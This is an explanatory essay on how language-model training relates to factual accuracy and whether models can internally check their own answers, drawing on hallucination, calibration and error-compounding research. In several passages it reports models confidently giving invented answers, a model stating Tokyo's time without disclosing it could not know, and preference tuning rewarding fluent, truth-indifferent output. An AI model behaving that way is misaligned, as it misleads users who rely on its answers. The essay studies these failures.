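# Next-token prediction, preference tuning and the missing internal check on correctness in language models

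## How language models are trained and what an internal check would have to do

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have been trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. They answer many questions correctly, but their wrong answers usually read just like their right ones.

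*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is one, but over ten trials the model replied "2" or "3". Two other models did no better, with answers as high as 7. The researchers also asked ChatGPT for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. It answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002, both of which were wrong. Two other models each gave a different title that was just as specific and also wrong.

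A hallucination is a plausible false statement presented as true. A person unsure of a count would count again, and a person unsure of a title would look it up or admit to forgetting it. Whether a language model has a similar check, and whether that check is reliable, depends first on what training rewards.

### Next-token prediction

Training begins with a very large body of text, which developers cut into tokens: words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, of which there may be hundreds of billions, so that the token that actually came next receives more probability. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for a text of *T* tokens is

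$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position *t*. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a token to which it gave a probability near 0 adds a great deal.

Every quantity in this formula describes text, and, as Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, no term in it refers to the world. An example with invented figures shows the consequence. Suppose a hundred passages in the training text contain the words "From the Moon, the Great Wall of China is", and 80 of them continue with "visible" and 20 with "invisible". The Wall is in fact not visible from the Moon. Treat each continuation as a single token and compare two models.

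| Model | Probability of "visible" (false) | Probability of "invisible" (true) | Average loss over the 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the proportions in the text | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Favours the truth | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.86 |

The copying model's loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, on the false continuation and −ln 0.2, or 1.61, on the true one. The truthful model's overall loss is far higher because it has a high loss on the 80 passages that repeat the mistake. Training on this text would therefore make it less truthful.

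*TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of test questions designed to bring out falsehoods of this kind, calls them "imitative falsehoods". Mistakes in multiplication, by contrast, occur because a model hasn't learned the patterns in its training text well enough. Larger models fit the text better, so they should multiply better but also repeat common misconceptions more often. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) makes the general point that the objective carries "no prior toward truth".

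The training loss depends on truth only through the text. When most of what people have written about a subject is true, the most likely continuation is also true, which is how a model trained only to predict text learns so much correct information. This link is weak when little has been written about the subject. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts spelling, which follows regular patterns that a model can learn, with a pet's birthday, which follows none. The training data also contains only examples of fluent text, with no labels marking statements as true or false. Kalai and colleagues prove that some errors would occur even if every sentence in the training text were correct.

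During next-token training, the model always predicts from real text and never from its own output, so it never reads back an answer of its own and receives a signal about whether it was right. In use, each token the model produces becomes part of the context for the next, so later tokens can build on an early mistake.

### What drives each stage of post-training

Next-token training yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes how a base model might respond to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after next-token training.

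Post-training normally starts with imitation of example answers, called supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning. The loss is still cross-entropy, but developers compute it only on the answer, not the question. In the early recipe behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, people wrote most of the roughly 10,000 examples. Now other models write most of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of an open model family's development, including a reasoning model that imitated about 2.3 million examples, largely the output of two stronger models. For one large set of programming problems, the developers ran tests and discarded solutions that failed. For prompts with precise formatting instructions, they kept only answers that complied. For ordinary conversation, they filtered for things like repetition, licensing and topic. The examples are therefore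 checked for truth only to the extent that someone tested them, and training pushes the model to imitate any false examples left in the set as strongly as true ones.

Good example answers are expensive to write, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better. Developers use such comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single score. The model is fitted so that preferred answers score higher than rejected ones, so it learns the judgement of the people (or the AI system) that made the comparisons. Lambert stresses that the preferred answer is often not correct. It only has to be clearer, safer or less wrong than the alternative, and both may be false. Judges who know the subject will mark down an invented dissertation title, but others have little to go on besides how the answer reads.

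In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The score usually covers the answer as a whole, so a single wrong date in an otherwise excellent page of history may lower the score only slightly, or not at all. Truth affects training indirectly, through the errors the judges noticed and how well the reward model learned to score answers as the judges did.

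Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. No human has to judge either answer. For their reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues had a model with 32 billion parameters write the preferred answers to 200,000 prompts and a model from the same family with 0.6 billion parameters write the rejected ones. The label shows which model wrote each answer, which is a proxy for quality and presumably a wrong one in some pairs where the smaller model was right.

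The proxy was still useful. In a development run, training on these pairs raised the average benchmark score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 70.3 to 72.9, while training it only to imitate the same preferred answers lowered the score to 64.5. A signal that doesn't directly test truth can make a model more accurate if it matches the truth often enough, but it cannot identify the cases where it doesn't match.

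Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the training stage that rewards the model for correct answers. The model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check. In Lambert's example, the problem is to sum the primes below 20, and the program extracts the final number from the response and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the solution against test cases. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a practical reason for preferring RLVR to RLHF. A program could unambiguously check the response to every training prompt, so training didn't need a separate reward model, whose noise could overwhelm the training signal.

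This check has two limits. It commonly covers only the final answer, so a solution in which two errors cancel out gets full credit. It also works only for subjects that have a checking program. In the reinforcement learning of the Olmo 3 reasoning model, about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts were general conversation, and another language model judged the responses, in some cases without a reference answer. The results of the 7-billion-parameter version fit this pattern. Between the DPO stage and the finished model, its score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 75.9 to 88.2, while its score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 24.7 to 23.7.

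Training recipes have since become more elaborate. According to Lambert, the developers of several large 2026 models first trained specialist models, around ten in some cases, and then trained one final model to take over the skills of all of them. The final model's training signal is the specialists' behaviour, which is only as closely tied to truth as their own training made it.

The handbook *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes imitation as teaching form, preference tuning as teaching taste, and verifiable rewards as teaching judgment. "Judgment" is too strong a word for the last stage, because in RLVR a separate program checks the answers, and the model no longer has that program after training. The model is rewarded for producing right answers, but the reward does not measure the separate skill of telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The model may develop that skill during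 training, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Calibration and discrimination

Such experiments need a way to score confidence. A model can express confidence through its token probabilities, statements such as "I am 80% sure", or behaviour such as hedging and refusing to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that these are not interchangeable because a model may do well on one and badly on another.

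A forecaster is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are right. The common measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

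Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. A value of zero is perfect, although the value can change with the choice of bins.

Cross-entropy training pushes a model towards calibration, because the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. But as Aboulalaâ notes, those probabilities describe which token is likely to come next. In the Great Wall example, the copying model gives 80% of its probability to a falsehood even though it is perfectly calibrated about the text.

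Discrimination is a separate property. It is how well a confidence signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An example shows how far the two properties can diverge. Suppose two forecasters give the same answers to ten questions, seven right and three wrong, and differ only in the confidence they attach to each answer.

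| Forecaster | Confidence in the 7 right answers | Confidence in the 3 wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.7 each | 0.7 each | 0 | 0.5 |
| Timid | 0.6 each | 0.5 each | 0.43 | 1 |

The flat forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but it gives all ten answers the same confidence, so a user can't tell which three are wrong and must accept all ten or none. Although the timid forecaster is badly calibrated, a user can remove all three errors and keep every correct answer by discarding every answer below 0.55. A simple rule that maps 0.6 to "right" and 0.5 to "wrong" would also fix its calibration, but no such rule can separate the flat forecaster's right answers from its wrong ones.

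Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC as the less useful measure for deployment because it ignores whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. That is reasonable for a user deciding how far to trust a particular answer. For an internal check, AUROC surely matters more, because a signal that cannot separate errors from correct answers gives the check no basis for acting, even if average confidence matches average accuracy. Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

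### Four requirements for an internal check

An internal check is a process inside the model that distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones and changes its output accordingly. A reliable check must meet four requirements.

An internal check has to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. AUROC measures this directly, but a useful check must do more than beat 0.5, because users and developers will soon prefer to switch off a weak signal that flags many correct answers along with the errors.

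An internal check has to be partly independent of the process that produced the answer, because otherwise it only repeats the answer. The two can't be expected to be completely independent, since they share the same parameters. A clerk who adds up a column of figures a second time in the same order may well repeat the same mistake, and does better to start from the bottom. DeepSeek-V3 gave a wrong count of the Ds in all ten trials, so asking it again would have exposed some disagreement between "2" and "3" but would never have produced the right answer. Imitative falsehoods are even harder to catch, because a misconception learned from the training text is likely to shape both the answer and any later assessment of it.

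The result of the check has to change what the model says. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The spread of dates was good evidence that the model didn't know, but each reply contained only a date. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) likewise notes that calibration is a property of a model's internal probabilities and does not by itself reach the user, who sees only text.

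OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Of the questions each attempted, the newer model got about 46% right and the older one about 24%, so the abstentions were probably not random. Because the models differ in other ways, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of abstaining, but it does show that two models with almost the same accuracy can differ threefold in how often they give wrong answers.

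Finally, the check has to work on unfamiliar questions. A signal can score well on a familiar test even if it depends only on the kind of question. If the test mixes capital cities, which models usually get right, with dissertation titles, which they usually get wrong, then scoring every capital above every title will rank most right answers above most wrong ones. That rule is useless for a question about drug doses. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts from theory that base models will be calibrated about the meaning of their answers, but the prediction covers only questions that resemble the training data. A fair test of an internal check therefore has to use kinds of questions that played no part in building it.

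Researchers disagree about whether training can produce a check that meets all four requirements. Some argue that training rewards plausible text, so a dependable test of truth has to come from outside the model. Kalai and colleagues hold that models guess because both training and the tests developers use to compare models give more credit for a guess than for an admission of ignorance. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* develops the more hopeful view that models learn how reliable their answers are while learning to predict text, although later training may damage this ability.

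## The view that training rewards plausible text and that checks must come from outside

Some researchers conclude from the training process alone that nobody should rely on a language model to test its own answers. In outline, they reason as follows:

1. The next-token loss depends only on how probable the model makes the training text.
2. A false sentence can be just as probable, as text, as a true one.
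3. So the loss does not by itself favour a model that tests sentences for truth over one that does not.
4. Preference tuning rewards answers that judges like, which favours truth only where the judges can recognise it.
5. So this training guarantees no internal check, and a dependable one has to come from outside.

The premises describe training fairly, except for the stage with verifiable rewards. The argument is weakest where it moves from saying that training does not guarantee a check to saying that the model has no dependable check. The next-token loss has no term for grammar either, yet models learn grammar because it helps them predict text. They may also learn to keep track of what is true, if that helps them predict text.

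### Form, meaning and indifference to truth

Bender and Koller (2020) gave an early version of the argument in *Climbing towards NLU*. They distinguish the form of language, the marks or sounds anyone can observe, from its meaning, the relation between those forms and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to communicate. In their view, a model trained only to predict strings cannot learn meaning, because its training data contains only form. It would then be unable to check whether a sentence is true, since that requires comparing the sentence's meaning with the facts.

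Their illustration is an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two English speakers stranded on separate islands. It learns to predict one person's replies from the messages alone, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well. But when the other castaway asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never had the chance to connect the word "stick" with actual sticks.

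Bender and Koller restrict their argument to systems that learn purely from form, and they accept that some text contains more than form. For example, Java code on the web includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the outputs it should give. A learner equipped to recognise these tests could learn part of what programs mean. Post-training gives today's chatbots much more information of this kind.

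They also argued that problems such as "Three plus five equals" were beyond any pure language model. When they had GPT-2, a model from 2019, continue those words, the continuations included seven, six, ten and five. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* later described an experiment in which models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters were trained only to predict the text of correctly worked mathematics problems. On new problems, the models gave the correct solution 96% to 99% of the probability they divided between it and about 17 listed wrong ones. Predicting text was enough to teach them to favour correct arithmetic over those errors.

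Critics of preference tuning often borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit", which he defined as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who must track the truth to hide it, a bullshitter does not need to. DeVilling (2025) applies the term to RLHF in *The Polite Liar*, arguing that raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, so truth "carries no gradient" and the model learns to sound informed without any intention to mislead. In one of DeVilling's examples, a commercial model with no access to a clock gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 p.m. It did not disclose that it could not know the time until the user challenged it.

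"No gradient" is too strong where raters can recognise errors, and indifference to truth seems to be a matter of degree. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces an index of this indifference and a test set of 2,400 scenarios, and reports that RLHF makes the problem significantly worse. If training can increase indifference, a different kind of training might reduce it. DeVilling hopes so too, and proposes rewarding justified confidence, including an "I don't know" where the model lacks evidence.

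### What next-token training favours

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* also tests directly whether the loss favours truth. Its training text contained each mathematics problem twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the probability a trained model assigned to the correct solution, divided by the total it assigned to that solution and every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that merely copied the frequencies in the text would score 50%.

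When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59% share. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the share was 49%, just below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, with shares of 55% to 57% against random errors and 49% to 51% against a consistent rule. However, the correct solution had a 56% share against one consistent rule of a different design, and the paper has no explanation for this.

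The premise that the loss does not favour truth is nearly right. The loss favours predictable text, and so it favours truth when errors vary. A misprinted date or a mistake in addition can take many forms, so a model gains little by learning any one of them. But a popular misconception, such as the claim that the Great Wall is visible from space, takes the same form everywhere, and a model can learn it as easily as a fact.

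There is also an indirect reason for a text predictor to keep track of truth. False statements tend to occur together, so a reader who notices one can expect more. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, measured this in 2,913 news articles. Annotators had marked about 2% of the events mentioned as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. (This is a rough stand-in for false claims, since an article may mention an event only to deny it.)

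The researchers then worked out how much a model gains by tracking truth in an artificial world. Each training example states two facts, such as the capital of one country and the capital of another. With probability ρ both are right, and otherwise both answers are random picks from a large number *A* of possibilities. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores whether the first one was right can do no better than give the correct second answer a probability of about ρ and spread the rest evenly. Its average loss on the second answer is

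$$-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{A}$$

A model that does notice whether the first answer was right has no loss on true examples and a loss of ln *A* on false ones, or (1 − ρ) ln *A* on average. The difference is the gain from tracking truth:

$$-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

The gain is largest, at 0.69, when half the examples are true. It falls to 0.056 when 99% are true and to zero when all are, so training a model only on true text would provide no incentive of this kind to learn the difference between true and false.

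Even the small incentive at 99% was enough. Small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training. After roughly 7,500 batches, their internal states also separated true examples from false ones. Next-token training can therefore produce an internal signal of truth without explicitly training for one.

However, the models did not use this signal to correct anything. After a false first statement, they lowered the probability of the right answer to the second, because in their training text one falsehood followed another. Similarly, Llama-3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, gave the correct answer to a question a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. In the artificial world, "true" also means only the answer that appears most often for a given subject. A model that learned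 to recognise truth in this way would presumably classify a widespread misconception as true.

### Compounding errors

A separate argument starts from how models write. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that autoregressive models, which produce each token from the ones before it, are bound to go wrong in long answers. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, sets out the reasoning. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If these errors are independent and permanent, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is

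$$(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance that the answer is still correct is about 37% after 100 tokens, and it drops below one half after 69. If better training lowers the error rate to 0.1%, the chance is about 90% after 100 tokens and reaches one half after 693. In a thread reproduced on the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepts that training can reduce *e* but holds that it cannot remove the problem.

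The algebra is correct, so the conclusion depends on the assumptions. LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. The assumption that errors are permanent matters even more. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* objects that a model reasoning in writing can notice a wrong estimate and replace it, so the chance of error can fall as the text grows.

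Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. If an answer that has gone off track returns with probability *r* at each step, the probability of being on track after *n* steps is

$$\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^n$$

With *r* = 0 this reduces to LeCun's formula. The table keeps the error rate at 1% and varies only the chance of repair.

| Chance of repair at each step | On track after 100 steps | On track after 1,000 steps |
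|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% | 98% |

With any repair, accuracy levels off instead of falling to zero. A one-in-ten chance of fixing a mistake at each step holds accuracy at 91%, however long the answer becomes. But if the same repair process also mistakenly turns a correct step into a wrong one 5% of the time, accuracy settles at about 63%.

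A model that noticed and fixed its own mistakes would have an internal check. LeCun's formula assumes that errors are permanent, and therefore that the model has neither an internal check of this kind nor an outside one, so it can't be evidence that the internal check is missing. Miranda proposes comparing the two formulas with real success rates at different lengths, but gives no measurements.

### Whether one mistake makes the next more likely

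LeCun also assumes in his formula that the error rate is constant. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a simple task that required no outside knowledge or planning, so models could fail only through mistakes in carrying out the steps. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

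Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far higher than the models' rate at the start, so the error rate rose as the task went on.

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because the model was reading its own earlier mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the first turn, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further with every increase in the share of errors. The largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect after an error-free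 history but still got worse when the history contained errors.

We would expect this from the argument about the training objective. The likeliest continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes, and a better predictor of text should be better at continuing the pattern. Llama-3-8B showed the same tendency after false sentences written by other people. For models of this kind, LeCun's formula is, if anything, too optimistic, because each mistake makes another more likely.

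The result changed for "thinking" models, which reinforcement learning has trained to write out a chain of thought before answering. The accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing the text towards succeeding at the task, or that the models may simply have worked out each turn afresh. Their chains of thought did not refer back to earlier answers, and deleting the earlier history also helped models that don't think first. The thinking models therefore seem to have avoided the effect of earlier mistakes by ignoring them rather than detecting them. This gives them some of the independence that an internal check needs, but they would still need a way to tell whether an answer is correct. Telling ordinary models to verify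 their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

Thinking also greatly lengthened the tasks that models could finish in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than six numbers. GPT-5, a thinking model from 2025, could add up 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. If LeCun's formula held, that would mean about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps. The formula is therefore compatible with very long correct answers. Once step accuracy is high, small gains in it greatly lengthen the feasible task. An increase from 99% to 99.9% makes it ten times as long.

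### Claims of impossibility and claims of no guarantee

The weaker argument for outside checks is that training does not guarantee a reliable internal one. DeVilling makes this argument about RLHF. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* makes it about next-token prediction, finding no inherent "truth compass" in the objective, though it makes no claims about commercial models. Bender and Koller come close to the stronger claim that a language model cannot have an internal check at all, but only for systems that learn from form alone.

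LeCun goes further. His presentation stated that language models "cannot be made factual", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. This claim concerns auto-regressive generation, and his preferred alternative has a built-in check. In the podcast interview, he describes a design in which a network scores how well a whole answer fits a question, and the system improves the answer until the score is good before turning it into words. He adds that developers already build a similar scoring network, the reward model in RLHF, but use it only for training.

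The broadest claim comes from Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*. The three authors, all affiliated with the company Duo Dimensio, want a model trained directly on numerical records to do the reasoning in fields such as insurance and medicine, with a language model only as its interface. They begin with a theorem. Suppose a question has *m* possible answers, and a written description of the data leaves η bits of uncertainty about which is right. Then any model that sees only the description is wrong with a probability of at least

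$$\frac{\eta-1}{\log_2(m-1)}$$

For example, let an insurer's loss have 1,025 possible values, and let the sentence "losses were worse than expected" leave 512 of them equally likely. The remaining uncertainty is 9 bits, so every model must be wrong at least 80% of the time, whatever its size. (The true figure here is above 99%, as the bound is a loose one.)

The theorem is sound, but it applies only to information that the text leaves out. A multiplication problem contains everything needed to solve it, and many facts that models get wrong are in their training text. Vandeventer and colleagues accept that a model can handle small problems when the data is in the prompt, but they maintain that calibration would still have to come from outside. They argue that a model's statement of confidence is only more text, learned from how people express confidence and not from how often they are right.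 Their own evidence only partly supports this. In research they cite, models' assessments of their own answers were informative on familiar material and less so on unfamiliar material, so the models had a partial check with a serious weakness.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models only to predict text, and the models learned to separate true statements from false ones. This is a further difficulty for the strong claim. Experiments on large models are needed to test whether such a signal can become accurate enough and can govern what a large model writes.

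*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) presents the best-known proposal for outside checks on planning problems, such as finding a sequence of moves that reaches a goal. It starts from the strong premise that a language model can neither plan nor verify a plan by itself. In the proposed framework, the model suggests plans and outside verifiers test them against an explicit description of the task. If a plan fails, the verifiers send criticism back to the model, which tries again. A plan that passes is valid by the verifiers' rules, regardless of how many earlier attempts failed.

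The modest claim is enough to justify this design, because a sound verifier adds a guarantee that training does not, whatever partial check the model may have. The design still depends on the model to propose something valid. If one proposal in five is valid and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will include a valid one 89% of the time. If the model keeps making the same mistake, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it counted the Ds in its own name, the verifier will reject every attempt and the user will get no answer.

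## The view that models guess because training and tests reward guessing

An outside verifier can reject a wrong answer, but that doesn't explain why the model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues, three at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, published a two-part explanation. They argue that next-token training makes some errors unavoidable, even when every sentence in the training text is true. Post-training could teach the model to abstain in those cases, but developers compare models on tests that give no credit for abstaining, so the guessing persists. They prove the claim about next-token training mathematically, but their claim about tests rests on an argument about incentives and is harder to establish.

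### From judging answers to producing them

The proof links the errors a model makes when it writes to the errors it would make if it were used to judge texts written by others. It divides all the plausible texts a model might produce into a set *V* of valid texts and a set *E* of errors. For hallucinations, an error is any text that contains a falsehood, and "I don't know" counts as valid. A classifier then labels a mixture of texts, half from the training data, which the proof assumes is free of errors, and half picked uniformly at random from *E*.

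Any language model can serve as this classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") be the share of the mixture that the classifier mislabels, and let err be the probability that a text the model itself produces is an error. Then

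$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted texts and their total probability in the training distribution. Next-token training tends to keep this gap small.

The factor of two arises because valid texts and falsehoods each make up half of the mixture. A falsehood that the classifier wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the mixture, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as much. If the classifier wrongly rejects valid texts that make up a share *q* of the training distribution, this adds *q*/2 to the classification error. A calibrated model puts about *q* of its probability on rejected texts. The valid texts among them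 can take up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that, since each has a probability of 1/|*E*| or less, and the rest must go to falsehoods.

For example, suppose the training data never mentions a certain person's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364 and the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It is wrong on the valid half of the mixture and right on the other half, so its error is 1/2. Because it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's true error rate, 364/365, also rounds to 99.73%.

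A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If the training text always gives a date, this model puts all its probability on a reply that never appears in the text. Its δ is therefore 1, and the lower bound on its error rate falls below zero.

Calibration in this theorem means agreement with the training text. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure predicts that text badly, so it is miscalibrated in this sense, even though its confidence in the answers it does give may match their accuracy perfectly. The classifier is used only in the proof. The model doesn't run it before answering, so it is not an internal check on correctness.

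### Facts that appear only once

Classification error is hardest to avoid for facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and Vempala had already proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model must hallucinate on such "arbitrary" facts, regardless of its architecture or the quality of its data. The 2025 paper extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

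Both versions use an idea of Alan Turing's for estimating the "missing mass", the probability that the next observation will be something new. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only specimens of their species in the catch. If she picks one of the 100 at random, there is a 20% chance that none of the other 99 belongs to the same species, so 20% is a good estimate of the chance that the next butterfly she catches will belong to a new species. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthday mentions in the training data concern people whose birthdays are mentioned only once, about a fifth of the birthday mentions in new text from the same source will concern people whose birthdays are not in the training data.

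Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. It is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. They assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method then produces a model with

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

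where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question *c*. The 2 counts the valid replies, which are the right answer and "I don't know". The term in *N* allows for an unlucky sample. The proof relies on the fact that nothing in the training data bears on an unseen birthday, so one may as well imagine that the date is drawn after training ends.

With a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates, the 2/364 term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points. The sampling term depends heavily on the amount of data.

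| Training examples | Sampling term | Lowest possible error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

Kalai and colleagues also show that the floor is close to the best possible, by constructing a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate, with 100 million examples, would be at most 20.1%. The model memorises every fact it has seen. On other questions it abstains exactly as often as the training text does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not cure the guessing, because the model learns how often writers abstain on a question, which is unrelated to whether the model has seen the answer.

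The 20% is a share of mentions, so it does not mean that the model is wrong about a fifth of all people. The error rate also weights each question by how often it appears in the training distribution, so Einstein's birthday counts for far more than a village postmaster's. A user who asks mainly about obscure people should expect a much higher error rate.

### How far the theorem reaches

Real data breaks several of the theorem's assumptions. Training text contains errors, and the same fact can be written in many ways. Kalai and colleagues expect both to raise the error rate further. The theorem also assumes that facts have no pattern. This suits birthdays, but a surname is some evidence of where a person was born, and a model can use such clues to beat random guessing.

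Singletons don't account for every hallucination either. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper published in Nature in April 2026, discusses references to books and articles, which models are notorious for inventing. Authors publicise their work, so most titles presumably appear many times, on personal pages, in CVs and in other people's reference lists. The singleton rate should therefore be low, and the theorem gives little reason to expect errors. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. If so, the invented dissertation titles they use as an example may result more from this weakness than from the rarity of the fact.

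They attribute errors of this kind to a poor model, and the general bound covers them too. Their example is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. When completing "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only the words "out of", so it can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Letter counting is a modern example, since DeepSeek-V3 receives its own name as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide most of the letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing, spells the word out letter by letter and then counts reliably.

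The 2025 paper stresses that these results do not depend on next-token prediction. The theorem applies to any method that fits a probability distribution to text, and the researchers consider producing one word at a time no more significant than the fact that people speak that way. The Nature version presents the results in terms of next-word prediction, although its theorem is just as general. LeCun's formula therefore expresses a separate objection, that models err because they write token by token.

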